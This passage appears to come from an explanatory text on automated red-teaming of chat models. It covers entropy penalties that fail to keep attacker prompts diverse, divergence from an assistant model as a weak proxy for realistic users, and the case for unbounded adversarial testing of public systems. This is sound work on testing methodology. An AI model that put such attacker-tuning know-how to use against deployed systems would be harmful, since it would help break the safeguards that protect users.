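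A weak penalty may not keep the attacker's messages varied. If one message scores 1 and the other 99 score 0.9, an attacker with λ = 0.1 uses the best one 2.7 times as often as each of the others. With λ = 0.01, it uses the best one 99.6% of the time. A hundred paraphrases of one question also raise entropy as much as a hundred different questions would, so a tester who wants different kinds of failure has to reward differences in meaning separately.

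An attacker can also write fluently without resembling a real user. A language model trained as an assistant tends to write complete, polite, well-organised requests, whereas people leave out important details, change their minds and get annoyed. An attacker that stays close to such a model writes the same way, so a low divergence is no evidence that it resembles the public. Logs from real users would make a better reference, provided they cover whole conversations. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the teacher and student drifted into exchanging empty messages, which no check of single, ordinary messages would have predicted.

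Hardly any patient wants the scratching robot to fail, but some users of a public chat system work hard to break it and share what they find. Strange text is therefore realistic input if someone has a reason to type it. Testing with a bounded attacker covers what ordinary users might run into, but a public system also needs tests without that bound, for the same reason that a Go program does.
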